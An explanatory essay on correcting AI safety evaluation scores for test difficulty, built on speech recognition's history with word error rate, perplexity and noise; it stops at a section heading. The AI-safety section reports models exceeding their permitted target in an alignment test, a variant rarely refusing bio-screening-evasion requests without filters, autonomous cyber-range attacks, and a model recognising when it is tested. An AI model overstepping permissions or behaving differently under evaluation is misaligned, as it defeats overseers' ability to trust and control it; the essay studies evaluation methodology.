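# Adjusting AI Safety Evaluation Scores for Task Difficulty: Lessons from Speech Recognition

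## Why test scores cannot be compared without knowing how hard the tests were

AI safety evaluation tests AI models for abilities and tendencies that could lead to serious harm. AI companies, government institutes and independent testing groups run the tests and often report the percentage of tasks a model solved or of cases in which it misbehaved. That percentage depends on the test as well as the model. A difficulty adjustment is any method for comparing scores from tests of unequal difficulty. Researchers in speech recognition, the automatic conversion of speech into text, have worked on such methods since the 1970s, and AI evaluators now face much the same problem.

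Raw scores can rank a worse system well above a better one if their tests differ in difficulty. Suppose system A solves 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while system B solves 85% and 30%, so A is better at both. If 80% of the tasks in A's test are hard and 80% of the tasks in B's test are easy, A scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50%, and B scores 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 30 = 74%.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Test that is 80% hard | Test that is 80% easy | Even mix |
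|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| System B | 85% | 30% | 41% | 74% | 57.5% |

A outscores B when both take the same test, by 9 points on the hard test, 6 on the easy test, and 65% to 57.5% on an even mix of the two. B appears to lead by 24 points only because it took the easy test and A took the hard one. B scores 33 points higher on the easy test than on the hard one, which more than offsets the 9 points by which it trails A on the hard test.

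Readers of AI results often meet this situation. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and an item is one question or task in it. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a benchmark with questions on subjects from history to genetics. Early that year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a newer benchmark of the same general kind, was 13.4%, by OpenAI's o3-mini. Lee (2026) gives these figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and remarks that the newer benchmark is plainly harder, but that it is difficult to say how much harder. Real items seldom come with the "easy" and "hard" labels that the tasks in the imaginary example had.

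When a test becomes too easy, real differences between models also shrink in the scores until they disappear. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. According to Lee, frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that chance could account for the differences. Knowing how hard MMLU is would not make comparisons within that range reliable.

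### Three meanings of "normalization"

People who say that they have normalized a score for difficulty may have done any of three things, and each calls for different data.

Each score may have come with a label describing its test, such as "50%, on a test in which 80% of the tasks were hard". The label leaves the score unchanged, but a reader who sees both labels will not conclude that B is better. Even together, the scores and labels do not show which system is better, because many combinations of success rates on easy and hard tasks would give A 50% on its test, and many would give B 74% on its own.

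They may instead have corrected the score by a formula. The figures of 65% and 57.5% are corrected scores, calculated by weighting each system's success rates on easy and hard tasks by the same mix. This requires the separate rates, which a published total doesn't show, and a choice of mix. An even split is convenient but arbitrary. The natural choice is the target difficulty, meaning the mix of task difficulties in the real situation that the test represents. For A and B the choice matters little. If *h* is the share of hard tasks, A's lead is 5 + 5*h* percentage points, which is always between 5 and 10. But the choice can determine which system scores higher. If a system C solves 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, it beats A only when fewer than a fifth of the tasks are hard.

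Another approach places all results on one scale. Each task gets a position according to its difficulty and each system a position according to its ability, so two systems can be compared even if they never took the same test. One way to do this is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate difficulty and ability together from a table of answers. The method needs some link between the tests, such as shared items, test-takers who took both, or an external measure. If A's 50% and B's 74% came from tests with nothing in common, statistics could not distinguish a strong system on a hard test from a weak system on an easy one. A single scale also misrepresents A and C, because it always ranks one above the other when their order actually depends on the task.

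### Where the difficulty comes from

Speech recognition is a good place to study this because its basic score is simple and anyone who has used a telephone knows what makes speech hard to recognize. The score, called the word error rate, is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words the speaker said.

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "turn left at the second light" and the recognizer outputs "left at a second light please". It has deleted "turn", substituted "a" for "the" and inserted "please", making three errors for six spoken words, a word error rate of 50%. To count the errors, a scoring program first searches for the alignment between the output and the spoken words that gives the fewest errors. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. A recognizer that turns "yes" into "yes it is" makes two errors for one spoken word,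 a rate of 200%.

The formula does not include the difficulty of the recording. The speech researcher Sadaoki Furui therefore writes in a textbook chapter, *Speech and Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2007), that comparing recognizers requires normalizing for the difficulty of the task each one faced. He discusses several relevant properties. Each is a difficulty axis, a property of a task or its test conditions that makes success harder or easier.

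Some of these axes belong to the task itself. Recognition gets harder with a larger test vocabulary and with higher perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that could plausibly come next. Difficulty also depends on the kind of speech. Furui ranks conversation between people as the most spontaneous and dictation to a machine as the least, and considers a lecture or a news broadcast easier to recognize than a conversation because the speaker is trying to be understood by an audience that cannot reply.

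Other axes of difficulty come from the test conditions. An experimenter can add or remove background noise, for example, without changing the task or the spoken sentence. Noise makes the beginnings and ends of words hard to detect and can cause the recognizer to insert words that nobody said.

Difficulty can also depend on which system is taking the test. A speech recognizer has a fixed list of words it can output. If a speaker uses a word that isn't on the list, the recognizer cannot get it right, but another recognizer whose list includes the word may have no trouble. Similarly, the same recording is easier for a system that has adapted to the speaker's voice than for one built to handle everyone. We can't determine this kind of difficulty from the test alone, and a label such as "80% hard" doesn't specify which systems the tasks are hard for.

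Perplexity and the rate of missing words describe only the written text, not how it sounds, so Furui concludes that a measure of task difficulty has to combine linguistic and acoustic factors.

### What safety evaluations test, and what depends on them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. The companies that build the models run many of these tests, and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio run others.

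A current example is the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026. The institute built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called Zero Energy to test whether a model could find and carry out an attack without human help. The researchers say that the network's security design had been reviewed and that they had planted no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The researchers tested the models without their cyber safeguards, and they caution that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on, as in public use.

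These three models took the same test, so comparing them is fairly safe, but comparing them with earlier models is less so. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older range, The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes that range as a small and weakly defended company network. A table of results would show "solved" for both Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and Astra on Zero Energy. The two achievements differ only in the difficulty of the ranges, which the institute has so far described in words, saying that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route. It is even harder to judge how success on a range would carry over to a real company. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the simulation had no security team watching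 it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Both would make success easier, but a record of 12 solved runs out of 12 does not show by how much.

An alignment evaluation tests a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to act when it could act otherwise, for example whether it is honest or follows its instructions. OpenAI describes one in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of a new model. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

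In this test, a model can fail the task and still pass the evaluation by stopping. The evaluation's difficulty depends on how strongly the task pushes the model to overstep, so a result of 0% means more if that pressure was strong. Comparing the scores also requires knowing the test conditions. OpenAI notes that the 48% came from Sol without its production safeguards, but it is unclear from that sentence whether Astra also ran without them.

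By the end of 2026, such results help determine how OpenAI safeguards its models. The company's policy for judging dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds called High and Critical. In August, test results and expert assessments together led OpenAI to say that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI confirmed the rating when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions because of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the successor model, lists one set of biological evaluations for the High threshold and another for the Critical threshold.

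Readers would learn very little from a single refusal rate for GPT-6.2 Astra without knowing which configuration was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one underlying model with different safeguards. In a test about evading screening, an early variant rarely refused requests when the separate filtering software for biology was switched off, while variants with full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all the requests even without the filters.

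Anthropic uses evaluation results to help judge risk and choose safeguards. It decided, with some stated uncertainty, to release Claude Fable 5.1 under the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. It also rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and found that outside testing by the research group METR supported this rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues against severe hidden misalignment partly on the grounds that the company's alignment assessment makes it unlikely. If the tests in that assessment were easy to pass, this part of the argument is weaker than it appears.

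Some of the thresholds depend on how difficult the task is. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. A solved cyber range supports that rating only to the extent that its defences resemble those of a hardened target, and the percentage of runs solved does not measure that resemblance.

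Even an unchanged score on an unchanged test can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, argues that similar scores therefore mean "we are losing ground", because Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. He may be right, but his argument depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test has changed for this particular model. That difficulty depends on the pairing of model and test, so a description of the test alone doesn't capture it.

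There are three ways to normalize a score: stating the test conditions beside it, correcting it by a formula, or placing all results on one scale. The question is which of these methods safety evaluations can use.

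## Perplexity and vocabulary size as measures of a speech task

Researchers first described the difficulty of a speech task by its vocabulary size. This was easy to count and plausibly related to difficulty, since a larger vocabulary gives a recognizer more wrong words to choose from and is more likely to contain words that sound alike. *Speaker Trained Recognition of Large Vocabularies of Isolated Words* (Rosenberg, Rabiner and Wilpon, 1982) measured the effect at Bell Laboratories. Six people read out 1,109 words of Basic English one at a time, and the recognizer had to identify each word from either the whole list or a random selection of 100, 200, 400 or 800 words. Each doubling of the list added a roughly constant number of percentage points to the error rate. For one speaker, the rate rose from 10.2% with 100 words to 12.9% with 200, 15.3% with 400 and 18.1% with 800.

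These were single words in no particular order. When a grammar rules out most of the vocabulary at each point in a sentence, vocabulary size is a much weaker measure of difficulty. A task with 1,000 words and a strict enough grammar can be easier than recognizing digits. According to *Formal definition*, a page of the 1997 handbook from the European standards group EAGLES, this was true of early systems such as HARPY and HEARSAY.

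Vocabulary size counts every word, whereas the branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next. The static version averages over the grammar as written, and the dynamic version averages over the points that a recognizer passes through in use. The conference abstract *Perplexity* (Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker, 1977) uses counterexamples to argue that vocabulary size and both branching factors are inadequate measures of difficulty.

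Two tasks can have the same vocabulary size and average branching factor but differ in difficulty. Suppose every sentence in tasks A and B has two words. Task A's grammar allows 50 words in the first position and 50 different words in the second. Task B's allows one word in the first position and 99 different words in the second. Both tasks have a vocabulary of 100 words and an average branching factor of 50. But task A has 2,500 possible sentences, while task B has only 99, and the recognizer already knows the first word of each.

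The 1977 abstract proposed perplexity instead and compared it with the older measures on three tasks from IBM and Carnegie Mellon University. In the last column, a phone is a single speech sound.

| Task | Vocabulary size | Dynamic branching factor | Perplexity per word | Perplexity per phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 | 2.14 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 | 1.69 |
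| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 | 1.52 |

The Carnegie Mellon task has the largest vocabulary but the lowest perplexity, even though its branching factor is almost five times that of the Raleigh task. In the Lasers task, the branching factor equals the vocabulary size, so any word can follow any other. Its perplexity is only 21 because some words are much more likely than others.

### From entropy to perplexity

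Perplexity is the number of equally likely next words that would leave a language model as uncertain as it is on average. In a speech recognizer of this period, the language model gave each possible next word a probability based on the words before it, without using the audio.

The derivation starts from information, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model gives a word the probability *p*, then learning that the speaker said that word supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits. A word with a probability of 1/8 supplies 3 bits, as many as three such questions. The entropy per word, *H*, is the average number of bits over all the words. For a test text of *Q* words to which the model gives the total probability *P*, Furui writes it as follows:

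H = −(1/Q) log₂ P

Perplexity, *PP*, turns the bits back into a number of choices:

PP = 2^H = P^(−1/Q)

So perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/*p* over the words of the text.

Random digits are the simplest case. If all ten are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/10 and carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The perplexity is therefore 2^3.32 = 10, the same as the vocabulary size, however many digits the speaker reads out. Suppose instead that the speaker says "zero" half of the time and the other nine digits share the other half equally. "Zero" then carries 1 bit, and each of the others, with a probability of 1/18, carries 4.17 bits. The average is 2.585 bits, so the perplexity falls to 6, although the vocabulary size and the branching factor are still 10.

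For a sentence, take "turn left at the second light" and a small model that gives its words these probabilities:

| | turn | left | at | the | second | light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Bits | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The six words supply 12 bits, or 2 bits per word, so the perplexity is 4. A single improbable word can raise it a lot. If the model had given "second" a probability of 1/1,024, the total would have been 18 bits and the perplexity 8. A cruder model that assigned equal probability to 1,000 words at every point would give the same sentence a perplexity of 1,000.

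Some grammars list which words may come next without giving their probabilities. For these, Furui treats the permitted words as equally likely and takes the geometric mean of their number. In the counterexample above, this gives √(50 × 50) = 50 for the first task and √(1 × 99), or about 10, for the second, which describes the two tasks much better. Jelinek and his colleagues had a more general solution. They showed that for any finite-state grammar, meaning one that can be drawn as a diagram of points and permitted steps, some set of probabilities maximizes the entropy. The resulting perplexity describes the hardest case the grammar permits. They also acknowledged that perplexity has weaknesses.

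### Words missing from the vocabulary

One practical weakness of perplexity is that a single word missing from the model's vocabulary makes the perplexity of the entire test infinite. If the speaker says "turn left at the second gasworks" and "gasworks" isn't in the vocabulary, the model gives it a probability of zero, and the reciprocal of zero is infinite. Researchers call such words out-of-vocabulary, and the out-of-vocabulary rate is their share of the words in the test. In this example, it is one in six, or 17%.

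A larger vocabulary lowers the rate of out-of-vocabulary words but doesn't bring it to zero. Hetherington (1995) found in an MIT thesis, *A Characterization of the Problem of New, Out-of-Vocabulary Words...*, that new words keep occurring and cause errors in the known words next to them.

The usual remedy for the infinite perplexity is to add an "unknown word" symbol to the vocabulary and give it some probability. This makes the perplexity finite, but a model can then score better by knowing fewer words. Ueberla's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (1994), gives the extreme case of a model trained on no text. It treats every word as unknown and predicts "unknown" with certainty, so it reaches the best possible perplexity, 1. Ueberla met a milder version of the problem in his own experiments, where his model appeared to get worse as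 he added training text. The model gave unknown words a higher probability than it gave the average known word, so learning a word tended to lower that word's probability.

He also measured how much the treatment of unknown words could change perplexity. He trained a model on 50,000 words of text and tested it on a text in which about 14% of the words were unknown. The same model had a perplexity of 260 when a single symbol stood for all unknown words, and 46,000 when it had to predict their spelling letter by letter. A reader who saw those two figures in different papers would probably conclude that the tests were unrelated.

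Ueberla's correction, adjusted perplexity, charges the model for not distinguishing between the unknown words. If the test contains *o* occurrences of unknown words and *m* different ones among them, then

log₂ APP = −(1/Q) log₂ P + (o/Q) log₂ m

The added term treats the *m* unknown words as equally likely. Furui prints the formula without dividing *o* by *Q*, which would make the correction grow with the length of the test. In a test of 1,000 words with 50 occurrences of 32 different unknown words, the term is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 bits, which raises a perplexity of 100 to about 119.

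An evaluator can calculate adjusted perplexity only after seeing the whole test text, and even with the adjustment, two models with different vocabularies may be solving different problems. Ueberla preferred to fix one vocabulary for all laboratories before the comparison, and used adjusted perplexity as a fallback when they could not agree on one.

### One test with four perplexities

An experiment by the speech researcher Chin-Hui Lee and his student I-Fan Chen showed that tests with the same vocabulary can differ in perplexity. The linguist Mark Liberman described the experiment in 2013 in *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* on Language Log.

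A traditional recognizer scores each candidate text using two probabilities. The acoustic model estimates how likely the recorded sound would be if the speaker had said that text, and the language model estimates how likely a speaker is to say it. The recognizer multiplies the two and chooses the text with the highest product. Lee and Chen changed only the language model, keeping the acoustic model, the training material and the test recordings the same. The recordings were of *Wall Street Journal* sentences that used only the newspaper's 5,000 most common words.

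| Language model | What it uses to predict a word | Entropy (bits) | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-gram | the two preceding words | 5.87 | 58 | 5.1% |
| 2-gram | the preceding word | 6.78 | 110 | 7.4% |
| 1-gram | how common the word is | 9.53 | 742 | 32.8% |
| None | nothing; all words equally likely | 12.28 | 4,987 | 69.2% |

Liberman noticed that in these results the log odds of an error rise almost linearly with entropy. Each additional bit multiplies the odds by about 1.8. On this evidence, perplexity looks like an excellent measure of difficulty.

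But the task was the same in all four runs, with the same people speaking the same sentences. The perplexity rose from 58 to 4,987 because the experimenters took knowledge of English away from the recognizer. If an evaluator used Liberman's line to correct the four error rates for difficulty, all four recognizers would come out about equally good, although one got 5% of the words wrong and another got 69% wrong. The correction would cancel out the difference in skill between them. Anyone who rates the difficulty of an AI safety test by how uncertain the tested model is about it risks the same mistake.

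The error rates themselves need some caution. In practice, recognizers don't weight the two probabilities equally. They score a text roughly as follows:

score = log P(sound | text) + C × log P(text) − penalty × number of words

Lee and Chen set the weight *C* to 15 throughout, the best value for the 3-gram and 2-gram models. With a weight of 14, the error rate of the 1-gram model fell from 32.8% to 31.05%, and they were still trying lower values. In a comment on the post, Rogier van Dalen pointed out a further problem with the last row. If all words are equally likely, the language model only penalizes longer texts, so its weight has the same effect as the penalty per word, and Lee and Chen would have had to tune it as a penalty. He also suspected that the recognizer was choosing at random between words that sound identical, such as "do" and "due". Liberman later updated the post to accept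 that the weight and the penalty made the experiment a poor way to compare machines with people on unpredictable speech. Better settings would probably reduce the error rates in the lower half of the table, but they wouldn't change the perplexities, which don't depend on the weight or the sound.

The straight line is also weak evidence about anything outside the four points. Liberman extended it to a vocabulary of 26,000 equally likely words and got an error rate of 90.5%, a projection he called unreliable. A commenter suggested instead that the error rate is proportional to the square root of the perplexity. This rule of thumb also fits the four results well, but it gives an error rate of 163% for 26,000 words.

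Perplexity does describe a task when everyone has to use the same grammar. One example is Resource Management, a standard test of the late 1980s with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Its organizers provided a "word-pair" grammar, which only listed the words that could follow each word and gave a perplexity of 60. Different laboratories ran their recognizers with this grammar, so "perplexity 60" described a condition they all shared, and differences in their error rates couldn't come from one laboratory having a better language model.

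*The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) reported that the recognizer got 96% of the words right with the grammar and 82% without it. Without the grammar, the perplexity was 997, the size of the vocabulary. According to documentation at the LDC, the consortium that distributes the recordings, Kai-Fu Lee's dissertation on SPHINX counted confusions between identical-sounding words as correct without a grammar and as errors with one. Scoring was therefore more lenient in the condition with the higher perplexity, so the 14-point gap understates the effect of the grammar.

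Newspaper text and ordinary conversation have no official grammar, so each laboratory builds the best language model it can. The perplexity it reports therefore depends on both the test and its model. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring every test with one reference model, whatever models the competing recognizers use. The resulting perplexities can be compared across texts, but they don't measure how difficult the audio is.

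### Comparing different tasks

A measure of difficulty should at least put different tasks in roughly the right order. ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a page from a speech recognition course at Mississippi State University, lists seven well-known tasks with their perplexities and typical error rates. It also gives a formula from William Fisher of the US standards agency NIST, dated May 2000:

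WER ≈ −12.37 + 6.48 × log₂(perplexity)

The last column below applies the formula to each task.

| Task | Vocabulary size | Perplexity | Word error rate | Fisher's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI Digits | 11 | 11 | about 0% | 10% |
| OGI Alphadigits (letters and digits) | 36 | 36 | 8% | 21% |
| Resource Management | 1,000 | 60 | 4% | 26% |
| Air Travel Information Service | 1,800 | 12 | 4% | 11% |
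| *Wall Street Journal* | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% | 37–39% |
| Broadcast news | over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% | 37–39% |
| Conversational speech | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% | 31–34% |

The three tasks with perplexities of 100 or more have the three highest error rates, but their order by perplexity differs from their order by error rate. Conversation has twice the error rate of newspaper text, even though its perplexity is about half as high. Resource Management has five times the perplexity of the air travel task but the same error rate. Vocabulary size can also be a poor guide to difficulty, since spelling out letters and digits, with only 36 words, produces twice as many errors as Resource Management with 1,000.

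Fisher's formula comes close only for conversation. For Resource Management it gives 26%, more than six times the actual rate, and below a perplexity of about 3.8 it gives a negative error rate. ISIP does not state which results Fisher fitted the formula to. He may have used conversational speech, since the formula matches that row closely, but this is a guess. If so, the formula may have worked well for comparing conversations, and the mistake would be applying it to other kinds of task.

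The table also mixes several sources of difficulty. It does not name the recognizers behind the error rates, and the tasks differ in how people spoke and what they spoke into, so we can't determine from it how much of the 30% error rate on conversation comes from any one of these. The table is still enough to rule out a correction based on perplexity alone, because it shows that two tasks with the same perplexity can have different error rates.

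Later theory doesn't supply a universal formula either. *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (Yang, Eminyan et al., 2025) proves a relation between the error rate and the logarithm of the perplexity that looks a little like Fisher's, but it gives only an upper limit on the error rate for a given task. It also assumes a perfect acoustic model, to isolate the effect of the language model. Under that assumption, a low perplexity guarantees a low error rate, but a high perplexity doesn't guarantee a high one, because the sound may still identify the words.

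### Words that sound alike

Letters and digits have a strange position in the table because of how they sound. "B", "D", "E", "P" and "T" differ by a brief consonant, and grammar doesn't help if any letter can follow any other. ISIP explains the table by saying that performance depends most often on the acoustic confusability of probable words that could replace one another in a sentence.

The Bell Laboratories experiment offers cleaner evidence because its words were equally likely, so perplexity equaled vocabulary size. Rosenberg and his colleagues compared the full list of 1,109 words with a list of its 605 one-syllable words. The recognizer made more errors on the one-syllable list for all six speakers, even though that list had lower perplexity. For the speaker with the worst results, the error rate was 43.3% on the full list, 53.4% on the one-syllable words, and 28.0% on the 504 longer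 words.

They proposed a measure of vocabulary complexity to account for this. For each word, one counts the number *q* of vocabulary words, including the word itself, whose similarity in sound to it exceeds some threshold. A recognizer that guesses at random among these words will be wrong with probability 1 − 1/*q*. A word that resembles no other has *q* = 1 and causes no errors, while a word with three close neighbours has *q* = 4 and is misrecognized three times in four. They call this error rate an overestimate, since a real recognizer does better than random guessing. They also suggest that the threshold depends on the speaker, because some people vary their pronunciation more than others, so the measure would depend on more than the word list.

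Sound-alike words can also make a better language model produce more errors. Ueberla (1997), in *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models*, gives an example with a vocabulary of four words:

| | are | bar | cookie | dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose that the speaker says "bar", and that the sound fits "bar" and "are" about equally well. Model 1 gives "bar" a probability of 0.3 and Model 2 gives it 0.2, so Model 1 has the lower perplexity on this word. But Model 1 gives "are" an even higher probability, so the recognizer chooses the wrong word. With Model 2, "bar" is more probable than "are", and the recognizer gets it right. The result depends on whether the correct word is more probable than the words the recognizer could confuse it with, but perplexity is calculated only from the probability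 of the correct word.

By the late 1990s this had become a practical problem. Researchers were building language models with much lower perplexities, but the recognizers that used them made as many errors as before, or more. In 1999 Clarkson and Robinson, in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, compared an ordinary 3-gram model with a mixture of smaller models for different topics and styles. They reduced the mixture's training data until both models had a perplexity of 134.4. On the same broadcast news recordings, the error rate was 37.9% with the ordinary model and 39.3% with the mixture. The two models gave the spoken words almost the same spread of probabilities, so Clarkson and Robinson concluded that the difference in error rate had to come from the probabilities of the words that nobody had said.

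Several groups looked for a replacement that would account for these competing words without requiring a full recognition experiment. Ueberla compared the probability of each correct word with the probabilities of similar-sounding words. Clarkson and Robinson combined perplexity with the entropy of the model's whole list of predictions. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, took the difference between the correct word and its strongest competitor, and ignored differences beyond a certain size, on the grounds that a larger lead doesn't help once the correct word is well ahead. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation between each measure and the recognizer's performance, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

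| | What they compared | Perplexity | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ueberla | 30 utterances | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Clarkson and Robinson | 50 language models | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Ito and colleagues, simulated recognition | 47 language models | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Ito and colleagues, telephone conversations | 11 language models | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The disagreement about perplexity probably has a lot to do with how much the models in each study differed. Clarkson and Robinson included simple and elaborate models trained on different kinds and amounts of text. In the simulation by Ito and his colleagues, all the models produced accuracies between about 80% and 85%. Perplexity can distinguish a poor language model from a good one without reliably showing which of two good ones is better.

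There are also reasons to doubt the proposed measures. Ueberla had few utterances and presented his result as a proof of concept. Clarkson and Robinson's gain is tiny, and most of it comes from taking the logarithm of perplexity, which alone raises the correlation to 0.966. Ito and his colleagues chose the cut-off points that gave the best correlation on their test data, found very different cut-offs in their two experiments, and could not say how to set them in advance.

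Other researchers went back to counting errors. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998) devised two substitutes for perplexity, one of them based on simulating the recognition process. Both predicted errors better than perplexity did, but Ito and his colleagues report that the three still concluded that only the word error rate itself was good enough, because the correlation was imperfect. As a compromise, McAllaster and Gillick (1999) proposed judging a language model by the word error rate on fabricated speech data.

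Many recent recognizers no longer have a separate language model whose perplexity one could report. They learn to turn sound into text in a single network, and pick up the habits of the language along the way. Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found a way to study them by measuring all the test sentences with one outside language model, kept the same throughout. They begin from an earlier finding by Klakow and Peters that error rates follow a power law:

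error rate = b × PP^a

The square-root rule from the Language Log discussion is the special case in which *a* is 1/2. But as acoustic conditions get worse, *b* grows and *a* shrinks, so a curve fitted to one set of recordings will give wrong predictions for another made in different conditions.

Robertson and his colleagues therefore gave up predicting the error rate from perplexity. They sorted sentences into bands by predictability, added noise at many levels, and compared the error rates of two bands at each level. The relation was roughly

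e₁ = e₂^k

where *e*₁ is the error rate on more predictable text and *e*₂ the rate on less predictable text. If *k* is 1, the recognizer makes no use of the extra predictability, and a higher *k* means that it makes more use of it. On clear recordings of audiobooks, *k* was 1.31 for an older recognizer with a 3-gram model and 1.57 for a large version of Wav2Vec 2.0, a neural network running without any separate language model. At a noise level where unpredictable text produces 50% errors, these values imply about 40% and 34% on the most predictable text. This separates what Lee and Chen's perplexities had mixed together, because the outside model describes the text and *k* describes the recognizer.

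The same measurements show that the text may matter much less than the sound. On the clear audiobook recordings, the large Wav2Vec model got 1.5% of the words wrong in the most predictable band, where the perplexity was roughly 30 to 90, and 4.4% wrong in the least predictable one. On recordings of African American speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, its error rate was 37.8% even in the most predictable band.

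## Noise, speakers and human listeners in speech recognition tests

Perplexity depends only on the words, so a sentence has the same perplexity whether it is read slowly in a studio or muttered in a moving car. To compare two speech tests, a reader also needs to know who spoke, how, and into what microphone. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, the US agency now called NIST, argued this in 1985 in *Performance Assessment of Automatic Speech Recognizers*. He listed the factors known to affect a recognizer's performance, asked testers to document them, and called undocumented tests "incomparable".

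Manufacturers were slow to follow his advice. In *Criteria in the design of experiments for speech recognition performance assessment*, Kingham (1989) complained that they all claimed their systems recognized at least 98% of words, but few described how they had measured this. According to Kingham, rates above 95% came in practice from very small vocabularies of dissimilar words, ideal surroundings and speakers with a consistent voice.

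### What the recording conditions do

The signal-to-noise ratio states how much stronger the speech is than the background noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has 10 times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) cites an experiment with spoken digits in which every recognizer had an error rate of about 2% in quiet. At 0 dB the error rate rose to almost 100%, or to 40% with the best method of adapting to the noise.

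The ratio looks like something a tester could simply measure and print beside the score, but it is less well defined than it seems. For one test in 1993, the organizers of a US government evaluation played music near people who were reading newspaper sentences aloud. They set the volume to give roughly 20, 10 and 0 dB at a microphone on a stand, while another microphone close to the speaker's mouth recorded the same sentences. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, report what NIST found when it measured the recordings:

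| Intended ratio | Measured at the stand microphone | Measured at the close microphone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 25 dB | 44 dB |
| 10 dB | 17 dB | 36 dB |
| 0 dB | 11 dB | 29 dB |

The speech-to-noise ratios at the stand microphone were 5 to 11 dB off target, partly because the speakers' loudness drifted during the session. With the same music playing in the same room, the ratio at the close microphone was 18 or 19 dB higher. When the competing sound was talk radio, NIST could not measure the ratio conclusively, because speech is hard to separate from other speech.

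The signal-to-noise ratio also depends on the filter. In a computer laboratory with humming equipment, the stand microphone had a ratio of 17 dB over the full range of frequencies, and 25 dB after NIST applied a standard filter that reduces low-pitched noise. A reported ratio of "20 dB" is therefore rather vague unless the microphone and filter are also given.

Microphones also differ in more than how much noise they pick up. In a 1995 evaluation, the best recognizer got 6.6% of the words wrong with a close-talking microphone and roughly 24% wrong with a cheap one that picked up sound from all directions. It made this many errors even though it had extensive methods for adapting to the microphone.

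Error rates also depend on whether the recognizer was trained on the speaker's voice. Recognizers that were are called speaker-dependent, and the rest are called speaker-independent. As Pallett explains in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested both kinds on the same recordings in June 1988, but not in its other tests. Using the same recordings at least ensures that a difference in error rates doesn't come from one group of speakers being harder to understand.

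How people speak also affects difficulty. If they pause between words, the pauses mark where each word starts and ends. In continuous speech the recognizer has to find the boundaries itself, and the sounds at the end of one word change those at the start of the next. Spontaneous speech adds false starts, half-finished phrases and careless pronunciation.

Mitch Weintraub measured the effect of spontaneity on its own by recording people in conversation and then having the same people read transcripts of what they had said aloud. Lippmann reports that the recognizer got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% wrong in the readings.

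### One common test and nine side tests

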